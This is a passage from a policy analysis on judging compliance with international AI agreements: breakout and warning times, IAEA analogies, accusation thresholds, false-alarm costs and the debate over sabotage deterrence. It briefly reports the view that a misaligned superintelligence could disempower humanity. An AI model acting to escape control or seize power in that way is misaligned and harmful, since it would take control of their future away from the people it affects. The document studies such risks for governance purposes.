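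Kun Li and colleagues tested 27 models in 2024 and found that seven (26%) showed identity confusion. After comparing the models' outputs, they attributed the confusion to invented answers rather than copying. In a 2025 paper, Sunbowen Lee and colleagues instead used prompts designed to make models contradict their stated identity, and treated the contradictions as a sign of distillation. Their measure can rank models by how often they contradict themselves, but it can't by itself show that distillation was the cause.

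Suppose 60% (an invented figure) of models trained on a rival's answers give the rival's name as their own, compared with 26% of other models. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.3, so an analyst who had put the chance of copying at 10% should raise it to 20%. A developer can also easily remove this evidence by training its model to give the right name.

### When opposed interests bring out the truth

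Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from people who want to influence the decision. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel considered an informed party that can say anything without penalty and whose claims nobody can check.

In a simple version of their model, a breach has a severity between 0 and 1. A firm knows the severity, and the government wants its response to match that severity. The firm wants the response to be stronger by a fixed amount, its bias. If the government believed exact figures, a firm with a bias of 0.1 would report a breach of 0.4 as 0.5, so the government can't rely on exact figures.

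The firm can still convey some information. With a bias of 0.1, it can credibly say only whether the severity is above or below 0.3. The government responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the middle of each range. When the severity is exactly 0.3, the firm wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. It prefers the weaker response when the severity is lower than 0.3 and the stronger response when it is higher. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no such boundary exists and the firm's claims convey no information.

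Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a more hopeful result in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it, so a sufficiently suspicious official can learn the truth from just one party. Suppose several developers have trained models of different sizes, and the official assumes the worst about anyone who shows no records. The developer with the smallest run shows its records to avoid suspicion. Those still silent now look worse on average, so the developer with the next smallest run does the same, and so on until only the largest is left.

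An official who lacks that expertise can rely on the opposed interests of the accuser and the accused. The accused shows evidence of its innocence if she leans too far towards finding a violation, and the accuser shows evidence of guilt if she leans too far the other way. That would be very useful to a government short of analysts, but it works only if, for every possible mistake, someone who would gain from correcting it has the evidence and can show it.

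In disputes over AI, firms often cannot prove their claims or do not know the facts. Anthropic has records of the requests to Claude, but publishing them would expose its customers and its detection methods. Alibaba has its training data, but it could not prove that none of it came from Claude without revealing all of it, and even then a suspicious analyst would wonder whether it had left something out. Both firms can therefore do little more than make claims that outsiders cannot verify, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Anthropic and Nvidia had opposed interests in the dispute over chip smuggling, but neither knew how many chips had reached China. The Pangu dispute was the easiest of these to check, because the models were public and critics could repeat the calculation.

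Rival firms can also share an interest in staying silent. If every large developer stopped and resumed training runs to stay under a cap, none would want to report a rival for it. An analyst who relied on firms to accuse one another would then miss violations across the whole industry.

### Why analysts would still need firms

For some activities, no other source can replace what a firm sees. Anthropic reported that it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A satellite or a power meter would not have detected the campaign. Ignoring sources that have a stake in the outcome would remove many false alarms, but it would also discard some of the earliest evidence of real violations.

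Firms have some reason to be careful about what they report, because a company that expects to report suspicions for many years loses influence if officials catch it inventing one. That risk restrains the company only if officials can eventually check its claims, and it may matter less to a company that urgently needs investors or a change in the law.

Firms can also produce evidence that others can accept without trusting them. The American agencies advise developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A developer could also give suspected accounts a distinctive, harmless mistake, such as an invented name for an obscure beetle. If a rival's model later used that name, anyone could see it.

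If half of copied models repeated the name but only one in 1,000 others did, the likelihood ratio would be 500, which would raise a 10% probability of copying to 98%. The developer would have to record the mistake with a neutral party beforehand, or critics could reasonably suspect that it had searched for a coincidence afterwards. It would also have to keep the name off the web, where a model might learn it without copying. Even a successful test would show only that the rival had used the answers. An analyst would need other evidence to find out how much compute the rival had used.

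## How much warning a violation would leave

An AI company can check whether a rival copied its model only after the rival has trained and released its own. If an agreement is meant to stop anyone from having a certain type of model, evidence that depends on the model's release may be accurate but come too late. The value of a compliance judgment therefore depends partly on how much time it leaves a government to respond.

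In nuclear policy, *breakout time* is how long a state would need, once it decided to, to make enough material for one weapon. American officials said that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lengthened this time from two or three months to about a year. For an AI agreement, breakout time runs from the decision to violate until the prohibited capability exists. *Warning time* is the part of it in which the other side can still respond:

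warning time = breakout time − detection − assessment − decision

### The standards nuclear inspectors use

The IAEA plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates the *conversion time*, how long a state would take to turn each material into metal bomb components. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA set *timeliness goals* for how soon inspectors should discover that a significant quantity is missing.

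| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

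The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made every other part of the bomb. Under these assumptions, a state could turn stolen plutonium metal into components in about a week, while inspectors aim to detect the theft within a month. For the most dangerous material, inspectors could therefore meet their goal even if they discovered the theft after the state had made the components, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

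The IAEA also chooses its error rates in advance. In 2001 it planned inspections for a detection probability of either 90% or 20%, and by 2022 it had added a middle level of 50%. To limit how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate, it set false alarms at 5% or less in 2001 and gave 1% as a typical figure in 2022. The hypothetical data-centre test described earlier also had 90% detection and 5% false alarms, and at a base rate of 1%, an alarm had a 15% chance of being true. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that chance to 48%. The IAEA's rates apply to measurements of declared material, and the agency has no comparable figure for finding a secret plant.

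Judging a whole country's compliance takes longer than checking one store of plutonium. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year, based on the state's own reports, IAEA inspections and other sources. A month-long training run could start and finish between two reviews.

### Choosing a significant quantity for AI

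Negotiators have not agreed on an amount of compute equivalent to the 8 kg of plutonium. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only four would ban training runs above a specific size. The limit is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another, and 10^27 in the other two. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest, which is a thousand times larger, in almost eight years.

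Better data would narrow the disagreement but not end it. Daley argues that governments have to make a political decision about the size of undeclared run that monitors must be able to catch, and how reliably and quickly they must catch it. Governments would also have to keep revisiting that decision, because the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

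Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster can calculate, one to 10^19 operations a second and the other to 10^20. These are the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A speed limit controls breakout time more directly than a cap on total compute does, because it sets a minimum duration for a run of any given size on one cluster.

### From the length of a run to warning time

Suppose the negotiators of the example agreement set their cap at 10^25 FLOP because they thought a dangerous model would take ten times as much. The breakout time is then the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^19, operations a second, so they would take about 29 days. Ten thousand H100s would take about 290 days. If training methods became six times as efficient within a year, a rate within the published range, these times would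 fall to about 5 and 48 days.

The table assumes that analysts take 10 days to detect the run and 14 to assess the evidence, and that their government takes 7 to decide. All three times are invented, and they are short compared with those in past disputes.

| Chips | Training methods | Breakout time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Current | 290 days | 259 days |
| 10,000 H100s | A year later | 48 days | 17 days |
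| 100,000 H100s | Current | 29 days | −2 days |
| 100,000 H100s | A year later | 5 days | −26 days |

A negative number means that the government makes up its mind after the run has finished.

Waiting for a clear breach also uses up some of this time. A run breaks the example agreement only when it passes 10^25 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would do on the third day. With current methods, 26 days would then remain before the model was dangerous. A run started a year later would still cross the legal limit on the third day, but it would produce the dangerous model on the fifth.

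Analysts can't count on detecting a hidden run after exactly ten days. Suppose they have a 90% chance of noticing it at some point in 290 days, with the same chance each day until they do. To leave 21 days for assessment and decision, they must notice a 290-day run in its first 269 days, and their chance of doing so is 88%. If the run takes only 48 days and the monitoring is equally good, they must notice it in the first 27 days, and the chance falls to 19%.

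### How long governments have taken

Governments have often needed years to settle whether another state had cheated. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in July 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete almost four training runs of 10^26 FLOP in the three years the IAEA's board took to reach its finding on Iran.

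A judgment can take less time than these cases suggest, because much of the time went on diplomacy and some governments preferred negotiating to a formal finding. Officials can move much faster when they think they must. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later. But his analysts had photographs of missiles, and there are few innocent explanations for missiles. A suspicious power reading could come from ordinary batch jobs, and an analyst might need most of eight days to find out whether it did.

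### Open and secret breakout

Vipin Narang, a political scientist whose work Allison and Herzog summarise, distinguishes several ways for a state to move towards building a bomb, including *hedging* by building up lawful skills and equipment, *hiding* a weapons programme, and *sprinting* openly in the hope of finishing before anyone stops it. A state that fears exposure may switch from hiding to sprinting, so an analyst who demands access to a suspicious site could shorten the warning time she is trying to protect.

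In an open breakout from an AI agreement, a government would expel the inspectors and use the chips they had been monitoring. Detection would take hours, but the government could use its largest data centres. Epoch AI lists two in the world with room for a million H100s, and a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

A state could also leave an agreement lawfully. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that signatories give four months' notice, which is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, although the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months.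 Four months' notice would let the signatories withdraw in time to stay ahead.

A signatory that withdrew would already have its buildings and chips. It could spend the notice period collecting data and running experiments below the cap, then train the model in 29 days on 100,000 H100s. If it respected the notice period, its rivals would still have about five months' warning. They might also disagree about whether it had left. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An analyst may therefore have to judge whether a state is still bound before judging whether it is complying.

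Secret breakout is slower, because a hidden site has to be fairly small. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be difficult. With 10,000, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes most of a year, and analysts may notice nothing for much of that time.

### What stopping or discovering a run achieves

A regime that detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and ship it abroad, but a model is a file that is easily copied. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it would fit on a portable hard drive. A government that promised to delete a prohibited model could not prove that no engineer had kept a copy.

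Stopping a run early helps less than it seems to, because developers save their models at intervals. If a foreign government halted a 10^26 FLOP run halfway, the violator could keep a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the cap. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, less than five months of progress would make up for the missing half.

A state that has trained a large model in violation of an agreement still needs many chips to gain much power from it. Serving the model to thousands of users, or running thousands of copies as researchers or hackers, requires those chips for as long as the work continues. Monitors who learned of the model late could still look for the chips, and the other side could resume its own development or strengthen its defences. Late detection therefore has some value, even though it can't undo the training.

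### What one run would give a violator

These figures suggest an argument that short breakout times force governments to judge on thin evidence:

1. One prohibited training run can give a state a decisive advantage.
2. Nobody can reverse that advantage once the run has finished.
3. The run takes weeks, while good evidence takes months.
4. A government that wants to prevent the outcome must therefore decide before it has good evidence.

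The weakest claim is that one run would be decisive. The 29 days cover only the final run, and DeepSeek and OpenAI both did a good deal of research before theirs. If a violator's experiments used three times as much compute as its final run, the same 100,000 H100s would take almost four months to do both. A failed run would add as many as 29 days. After training, the state would have to test the model and adapt it to some military or economic purpose, and nobody knows how long that would take.

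A careful violator would do as much of this as possible beforehand. The example agreement allows any number of experiments below 10^25 FLOP, so a state could hedge for years and begin the violation only when it was ready. The IAEA makes the same assumption when it excludes plant construction from its conversion times. Under that assumption, 29 days is the right figure for planning, though it is a poor prediction of what an unprepared state could do.

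A state that had trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP before the agreement could be faster still, because it could continue from that model and might halve the run. AI systems could also speed up the research. Scher and Thiergart worry that states would use them to find ways around an agreement, such as methods for training a model on chips with slow connections between them.

The most detailed recent estimate measures breakout in months of research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused development, with the follower six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. If it cheats while the leader stands still, it has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it approaches. In the simplest version, it catches up after

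(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months,

where G is the gap in capability, a is the progress it makes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. If copying provides 80% of its progress at the start, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months.

In Gan's full model, a country that cheats at the start of the pause also takes 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. It takes 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months if it cheated at the start.

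Overtaking the leader might still not be decisive. In Gan's calibration, if the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits it out, the leader is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 40. After overtaking the leader, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could exploit its temporary lead, for instance by breaking into the leader's computer networks.

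Less warning also makes cheating more tempting. In Gan's example, which uses invented values, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2, and the race that follows a timely discovery 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p, which equals 2.5 when p is 32%. Monitors can therefore deter cheating even if they probably wouldn't catch it in time, although 68% of any breakouts that happened anyway would succeed. Monitors would need to find violations about 13 times as quickly to keep that 32% chance if breakout took 29 days instead of 12 months.

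Quicker detection costs more. With Gan's figures, monitoring is no longer worth its price once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause. Halving the price would delay that point to month 32.

Gan presents all this as an illustration and concedes that the main values behind the payoffs are not based on evidence. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, within the group's range of four to eight, but the catch-up time is the group's own judgment.

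The AI Futures Project favours an agreement of this kind. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes a five-year pause in frontier development, about three times as long as a pause could last in Gan's model without cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

### When little time and thin evidence coincide

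The argument also depends on the evidence being weak and the breakout being short at the same time, and often only one of these is true. If a government expels inspectors from a data centre with a million H100s, its rival may have three days to respond but will have little doubt that something is wrong. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s produces much weaker evidence, but with current methods analysts would have months to gather better evidence.

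Both problems arise when the operator of a large declared site lies about its work. Suppose the operator says its 100,000 H100s are summarising documents, and the power meter shows the steady rhythm that both training and batch serving produce. The meter could raise an alarm within half an hour, but a prohibited run would finish in 29 days. If the operator took two weeks to hand over its job records and analysts took another two to check them, the other government would have one day left to decide and act.

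Better training methods would shorten the warning time for smaller sites too. Once 10,000 H100s can produce the dangerous model in 48 days, analysts no longer have most of a year to investigate a hidden site of that size, and the evidence of the site is as weak as before.

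## Whether false alarms or missed violations cost more

A government that is short of time has to act on the evidence it has, and whether that evidence is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed violation would do. A criminal court convicts only when guilt is close to certain, because most people think it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. An airport evacuates a terminal over an unattended bag that is almost certainly harmless, because missing a bomb would be much worse than evacuating for nothing. A government judging compliance with an AI agreement could take either approach.

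### The accusation threshold

Let p be the probability of a violation, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. A government that accuses expects to lose (1 − p) × F, because the accusation is a mistake only if the other state was complying. A government that stays silent expects to lose p × M. Accusing is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If R stands for M/F, the ratio of the two costs, this becomes:

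accuse if p > 1/(1 + R)

If both mistakes are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 1%. An alarm that is 15% likely to be true, like the one in the earlier example, justifies an accusation only if R is greater than about 5.5.

M includes only the harm that an accusation would prevent. Suppose R would be 100 if accusing a violator always stopped the training run. If an accusation stops the run only one time in five, R falls to 20 and the threshold rises from 1% to about 5%. A government that learns of a run on its last day gains little from an accusation, so it needs stronger evidence than it would have needed a month earlier, even though the matter feels more urgent.

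High values of R have the odd consequence of justifying accusations that are probably false. With R at 100, the exact threshold is 0.99%. If 1% of the 1,000 declared data centres in the example agreement are violating, each site's chance of violating is above the threshold before any testing, and the government should accuse all of them. After testing, it should accuse the 59 sites that the test flagged, about 50 of which are innocent. Even if only one site in 1,000 were violating, an alarm would have a 1.8% chance of being true, which would still be high enough to justify an accusation.

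This is reasonable on its own terms, because catching nine violators then prevents as much harm as 900 false alarms cause. But the rule assumes that the fiftieth false accusation does no more harm than the first, and that the government can't wait for better evidence. If the government waited for a second, independent alarm from an equally good test, it would accuse about eight of the ten violators and two or three innocent sites. It would miss about one more violator than if it accused after one alarm, but make 47 fewer false accusations. Waiting is better unless R is above about 52.

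### What a missed violation could cost

Scher and colleagues think that a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction. Nobody could then correct the mistake or learn from it. They think humanity could probably survive some other dangers of AI, such as wars and mass unemployment. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

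The 10% is an opinion, not a measurement. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

A missed violation could also be disastrous if the violator kept control of its AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates it, arguing that a state with sole access to superintelligence might defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents and that those rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully.

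Their critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state could get so far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems doing AI research without human help could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. However, they also say that most projections allow months or years between the start of such research and superintelligence, in reply to another critic who objects that this could happen too fast for anyone to respond. If so, a government that missed the first violation would often have another chance to notice.

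An analyst also has to consider how likely a violation is to end in disaster. Some breaches, such as an oversized weather model, would be harmless. If missing a dangerous violation does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, but only one violation in 50 is dangerous and missing the rest does no harm, the average R is 2. The threshold is then 33% rather than 1%.

### What a false alarm could cost

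A missed violation is not necessarily a worse mistake than a false alarm, because either can lead to extinction. If an unjustified accusation destroys the agreement, both states may resume the race they signed it to prevent. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

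Suppose that a missed violation has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and a renewed race has a 10% chance. (Both figures are invented.) If a false accusation always ended the agreement, R would be 20/10, or 2, and the threshold would be 33%. If it ended the agreement one time in four, R would be 8 and the threshold 11%.

The size of the catastrophe does not affect these results, because it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and someone who expects it to cause a severe depression should use the same threshold, provided they agree on the probabilities. The threshold depends on whether one secret project is more dangerous than an open race, and on how likely an accusation is to start that race. If the race is more dangerous and the accusation is certain to start it, R is less than 1 and the government should accuse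 only when a violation is more likely than not.

False accusations also make later ones less persuasive. A government that accused every flagged site in the example would be right about nine times in 59, or 15% of the time. If it then asked other countries to join in sanctions, they could reasonably give its next accusation a 15% chance of being true. A government that waited for two independent alarms before accusing a site would be right 77% of the time.

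A wrongly accused state may retaliate before it clears its name. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. In the scenario, the United States sabotages the project and China retaliates.

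### War on ambiguous evidence

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled when a state would go to war to stop a rival from arming. If the state can see everything its rival builds, there is no war, because the rival expects an attack and doesn't arm. Secrecy changes this. A simplified version of their argument goes as follows:

1. If the rival never armed, the state would never attack without evidence. The rival could then gain by arming in secret.
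2. If the rival usually armed, the state would attack even without evidence, and arming would not pay.
3. The two therefore settle between these extremes. The rival arms just often enough that the state, when it finds no evidence, is undecided about attacking, and the state sometimes attacks anyway.

The state is undecided when the probability that its rival has armed equals its threshold, 1/(1 + R), where F is now the state's loss from attacking an innocent rival. If war is so damaging to the state that the threshold is 50%, half of the attacks made without evidence hit a rival that has not armed. If war is effective enough, and does the state little enough damage, to bring the threshold down to 1%, the rival hardly ever arms, but 99% of these attacks hit an innocent rival. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against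 rivals that aren't arming.

Their example, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, also fits their finding that powerful states may attack weaker ones on ambiguous evidence, because a weaker state can do less damage in return. The United States and China could hurt each other far more, which should make both of them more careful about open war. That caution would apply less to secret sabotage, since a cyberattack on a data centre costs much less than an invasion and the attacker might hope that nobody would trace it. The model implies that a state with good cyber weapons would use them on weaker evidence, so more of its targets would be innocent.

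### Punishing on unreliable signals

A government could avoid false alarms by never punishing anyone, but its rival would then have no reason to comply. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies this problem with a model in which firms agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that someone cheated or that customers bought less.

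The firms solve this by agreeing that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they will all produce freely for a fixed period and then go back to cooperating. Nobody cheats, because cheating would make such a price war more likely. Price wars still happen because demand sometimes falls, and every one is a false alarm. The firms know this but fight the price war anyway, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

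Suspending an agreement for a fixed period lets it survive false alarms. Suppose an AI agreement has a 5% chance of a serious false alarm each year. If one alarm ends it for good, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If each alarm suspends it for six months, it is in force more than 97% of the time on average.

However, a suspension that lets both sides train whatever they like would be a bad punishment in an AI agreement. Firms can raise prices again after a price war, but 100,000 H100s can finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in only 29 days, and nobody can reliably undo the result. The penalty would have to leave the cap in place. Daley suggests stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

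The political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke asked how rivals with imperfect intelligence can restrain each other's arming in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). Matching whatever the other side appears to have done is dangerous for such rivals. If Washington mistook a Chinese cloud project for a violation and replied with a prohibited training run, Beijing would have good evidence of a real American violation and might start a run too. Both states would then have broken the agreement, and investigators who later found the Chinese run might conclude that Washington had been right from the start.

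### How false alarms weaken deterrence

A more sensitive test catches more violators but can deter cheating less if it also accuses more compliant states. A state deciding whether to cheat compares its chance of punishment if it cheats with its chance if it complies. If monitors accuse 90% of violators and 5% of compliant states, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 85 percentage points. If they lower their standard of proof and accuse 97% of violators but 40% of compliant states, cheating raises it by only 57 points.

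| | Strict standard | Loose standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accused if violating | 90% | 97% |
| Accused if compliant | 5% | 40% |
| Added by violating | 85 points | 57 points |
| Added cost if punishment costs 10 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Punishment needed to deter a gain of 7 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Expected loss for a compliant state at that punishment | 0.4 | 4.9 |

If a state would gain 7 from cheating and lose 10 from punishment, only the strict standard deters it, even though the loose one catches more violators. The monitors could make the loose standard deter it too by raising the punishment to 12.3, but a state that never cheated would then expect to lose 4.9 through false accusations and might reasonably refuse to sign.

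The comparison assumes that the monitors punish every state they accuse. If an accused state can usually prove its innocence, the loose standard does less damage, because fewer compliant states are punished.

### The dispute over sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't need an agreement, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage would discourage the attempt. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on striking first rather than retaliating. The sabotage could escalate from secret interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

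According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. Critics doubt that either condition can be met.

Jason Ross Arnold's commentary in AI Frontiers focuses on how hard it is to observe a rival's progress in AI. Chips and data centres are visible but reveal little about new algorithms, which is partly why DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to follow. Each side has an incentive to appear further behind than it is, so a rival's claims of slow progress would reassure nobody. Arnold worries most about a spiral in which each government fears that the other is about to strike and decides to strike first. This could happen even if neither had done anything prohibited or believed that the other had.

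A rival's progress is hard to see. Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave a figure for DeepSeek's chips that implied about twice the computing power that SemiAnalysis later estimated. A government that planned its sabotage around his figure would probably have greatly overestimated the threat.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their main objection, which one of them later restated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit the other hard enough without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They argue that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, that security at most laboratories is poor, and that a powerful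 state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years.

If the RAND researchers are right that sabotage would barely slow a rival down, a mistaken attack is less likely. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state attacks without evidence because attacking works. Ineffective sabotage isn't worth the risk of retaliation, so the threat of it deters little, but states also have little reason to attack on weak evidence. If sabotage is effective, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the quality of the evidence matters far more.

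Rehman and colleagues also object that a state has little to lose by continuing its project and risking sabotage, because sabotage would take from it only the project, which it would also lose by stopping voluntarily. In the table's terms, guilt adds almost nothing to the penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that continued would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow it down. They add that by ignoring several milder attacks, the state would show that it meant to win whatever the consequences, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures.

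Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a threat needs a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a government knows whether it is attacking a power grid but may not know whether a rival will see its companies' data centres as a bid for superintelligence. If ordinary commercial work can provoke sabotage, a state gains less safety by restraining itself.

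The central charge against MAIM is that poor intelligence would cause mistaken attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja concede this danger but blame it on the race to build superintelligence. They argue that states that expected a rival to build it would be tempted to strike early even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the proposal at least asks states to discuss their limits and start with mild measures. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly predicts that the risk of escalation would rise under sabotage deterrence, but also under a race.

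The answer therefore depends on what sabotage is compared with. A sabotage regime with inspections and agreed steps could well produce fewer false alarms than an unrestrained race. But two states that already have a working agreement can ask a question or send an inspector, and sabotage compares badly with those options.

### A separate threshold for each response

The government can respond in many ways besides the two considered so far, accusing and staying silent, and a mistaken question does much less harm than a mistaken attack. The same reasoning gives each response its own threshold. The costs and benefits in the table are all invented and in the same arbitrary units.

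| Response | Cost if the state is innocent | Benefit if it is guilty | Better than nothing above | Best of the four above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential question | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Inspection | 1 | 20 | 5% | 8% |
| Public charge | 20 | 30 | 40% | 66% |
| Sabotage | 200 | 50 | 80% | 90% |

An alarm that is 15% likely to be true justifies an inspection but nothing stronger. This makes a very high R much less odd. A government terrified of missing a violation can ask about every alarm without accusing anybody, and most of its questions will have innocent answers.

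The milder steps also help show whether the stronger ones are justified. Suppose inspectors find signs of a violation at 80% of sites with a violation and 2% of sites without one. If they find signs at the flagged site, the probability of a violation rises from 15% to 88%, which is enough for a public charge but not quite enough for sabotage. If they find nothing, it falls to about 4%.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes a sequence of this kind. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. If the complaining state isn't satisfied, it can ask an Executive Council for a *challenge inspection* of the suspected site. The host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. If the Council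 finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

Inspectors could make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If the 59 flagged sites in the example were split evenly between the two states, each would have about 30, so about a third of the sites would have to wait until the next year. Clear answers to the earlier questions might shorten the list.

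A more serious problem is that some milder steps are harder to take than the most drastic one. A challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. A single state needs only "credible evidence" to take protective action, which the Council reviews afterwards. A government that couldn't get an inspection approved might attack a site it would have preferred to visit.

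The draft contains safeguards. Protective actions are a last resort, the attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the Council can penalise an attack it finds unnecessary. The other parties also promise not to retaliate against measured actions. But a state whose data centre had been bombed by mistake might not feel bound by that promise.

### When there is no time for the milder steps

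Outside emergencies, the draft requires sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council before any protective action. A state may skip these steps in "time-sensitive situations", which with AI could be most of the time. If the Council took three days to order an inspection and the inspectors needed five days at the site (both figures are invented), the whole sequence would take two weeks from the first complaint, about half of a 29-day run. If better methods shortened the run to five days, it could finish before the accused state had to answer the first question. Scher and colleagues accept that even five days may prove too long.

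Losing the milder steps doesn't by itself make an attack on weak evidence reasonable. In the table, when all four responses are available, sabotage is the best choice only if the probability that the state is guilty is above 90%. If the government can only sabotage or wait, the threshold falls to 80%, still far above 15%. Justifying sabotage at 15% requires arguing that stopping a guilty state is worth much more than the table assumes. If it were worth 5,000 instead of 50, the threshold would be about 4%. The main disagreement is therefore over how much stopping a guilty state is worth, and time pressure only forces governments to confront that question.

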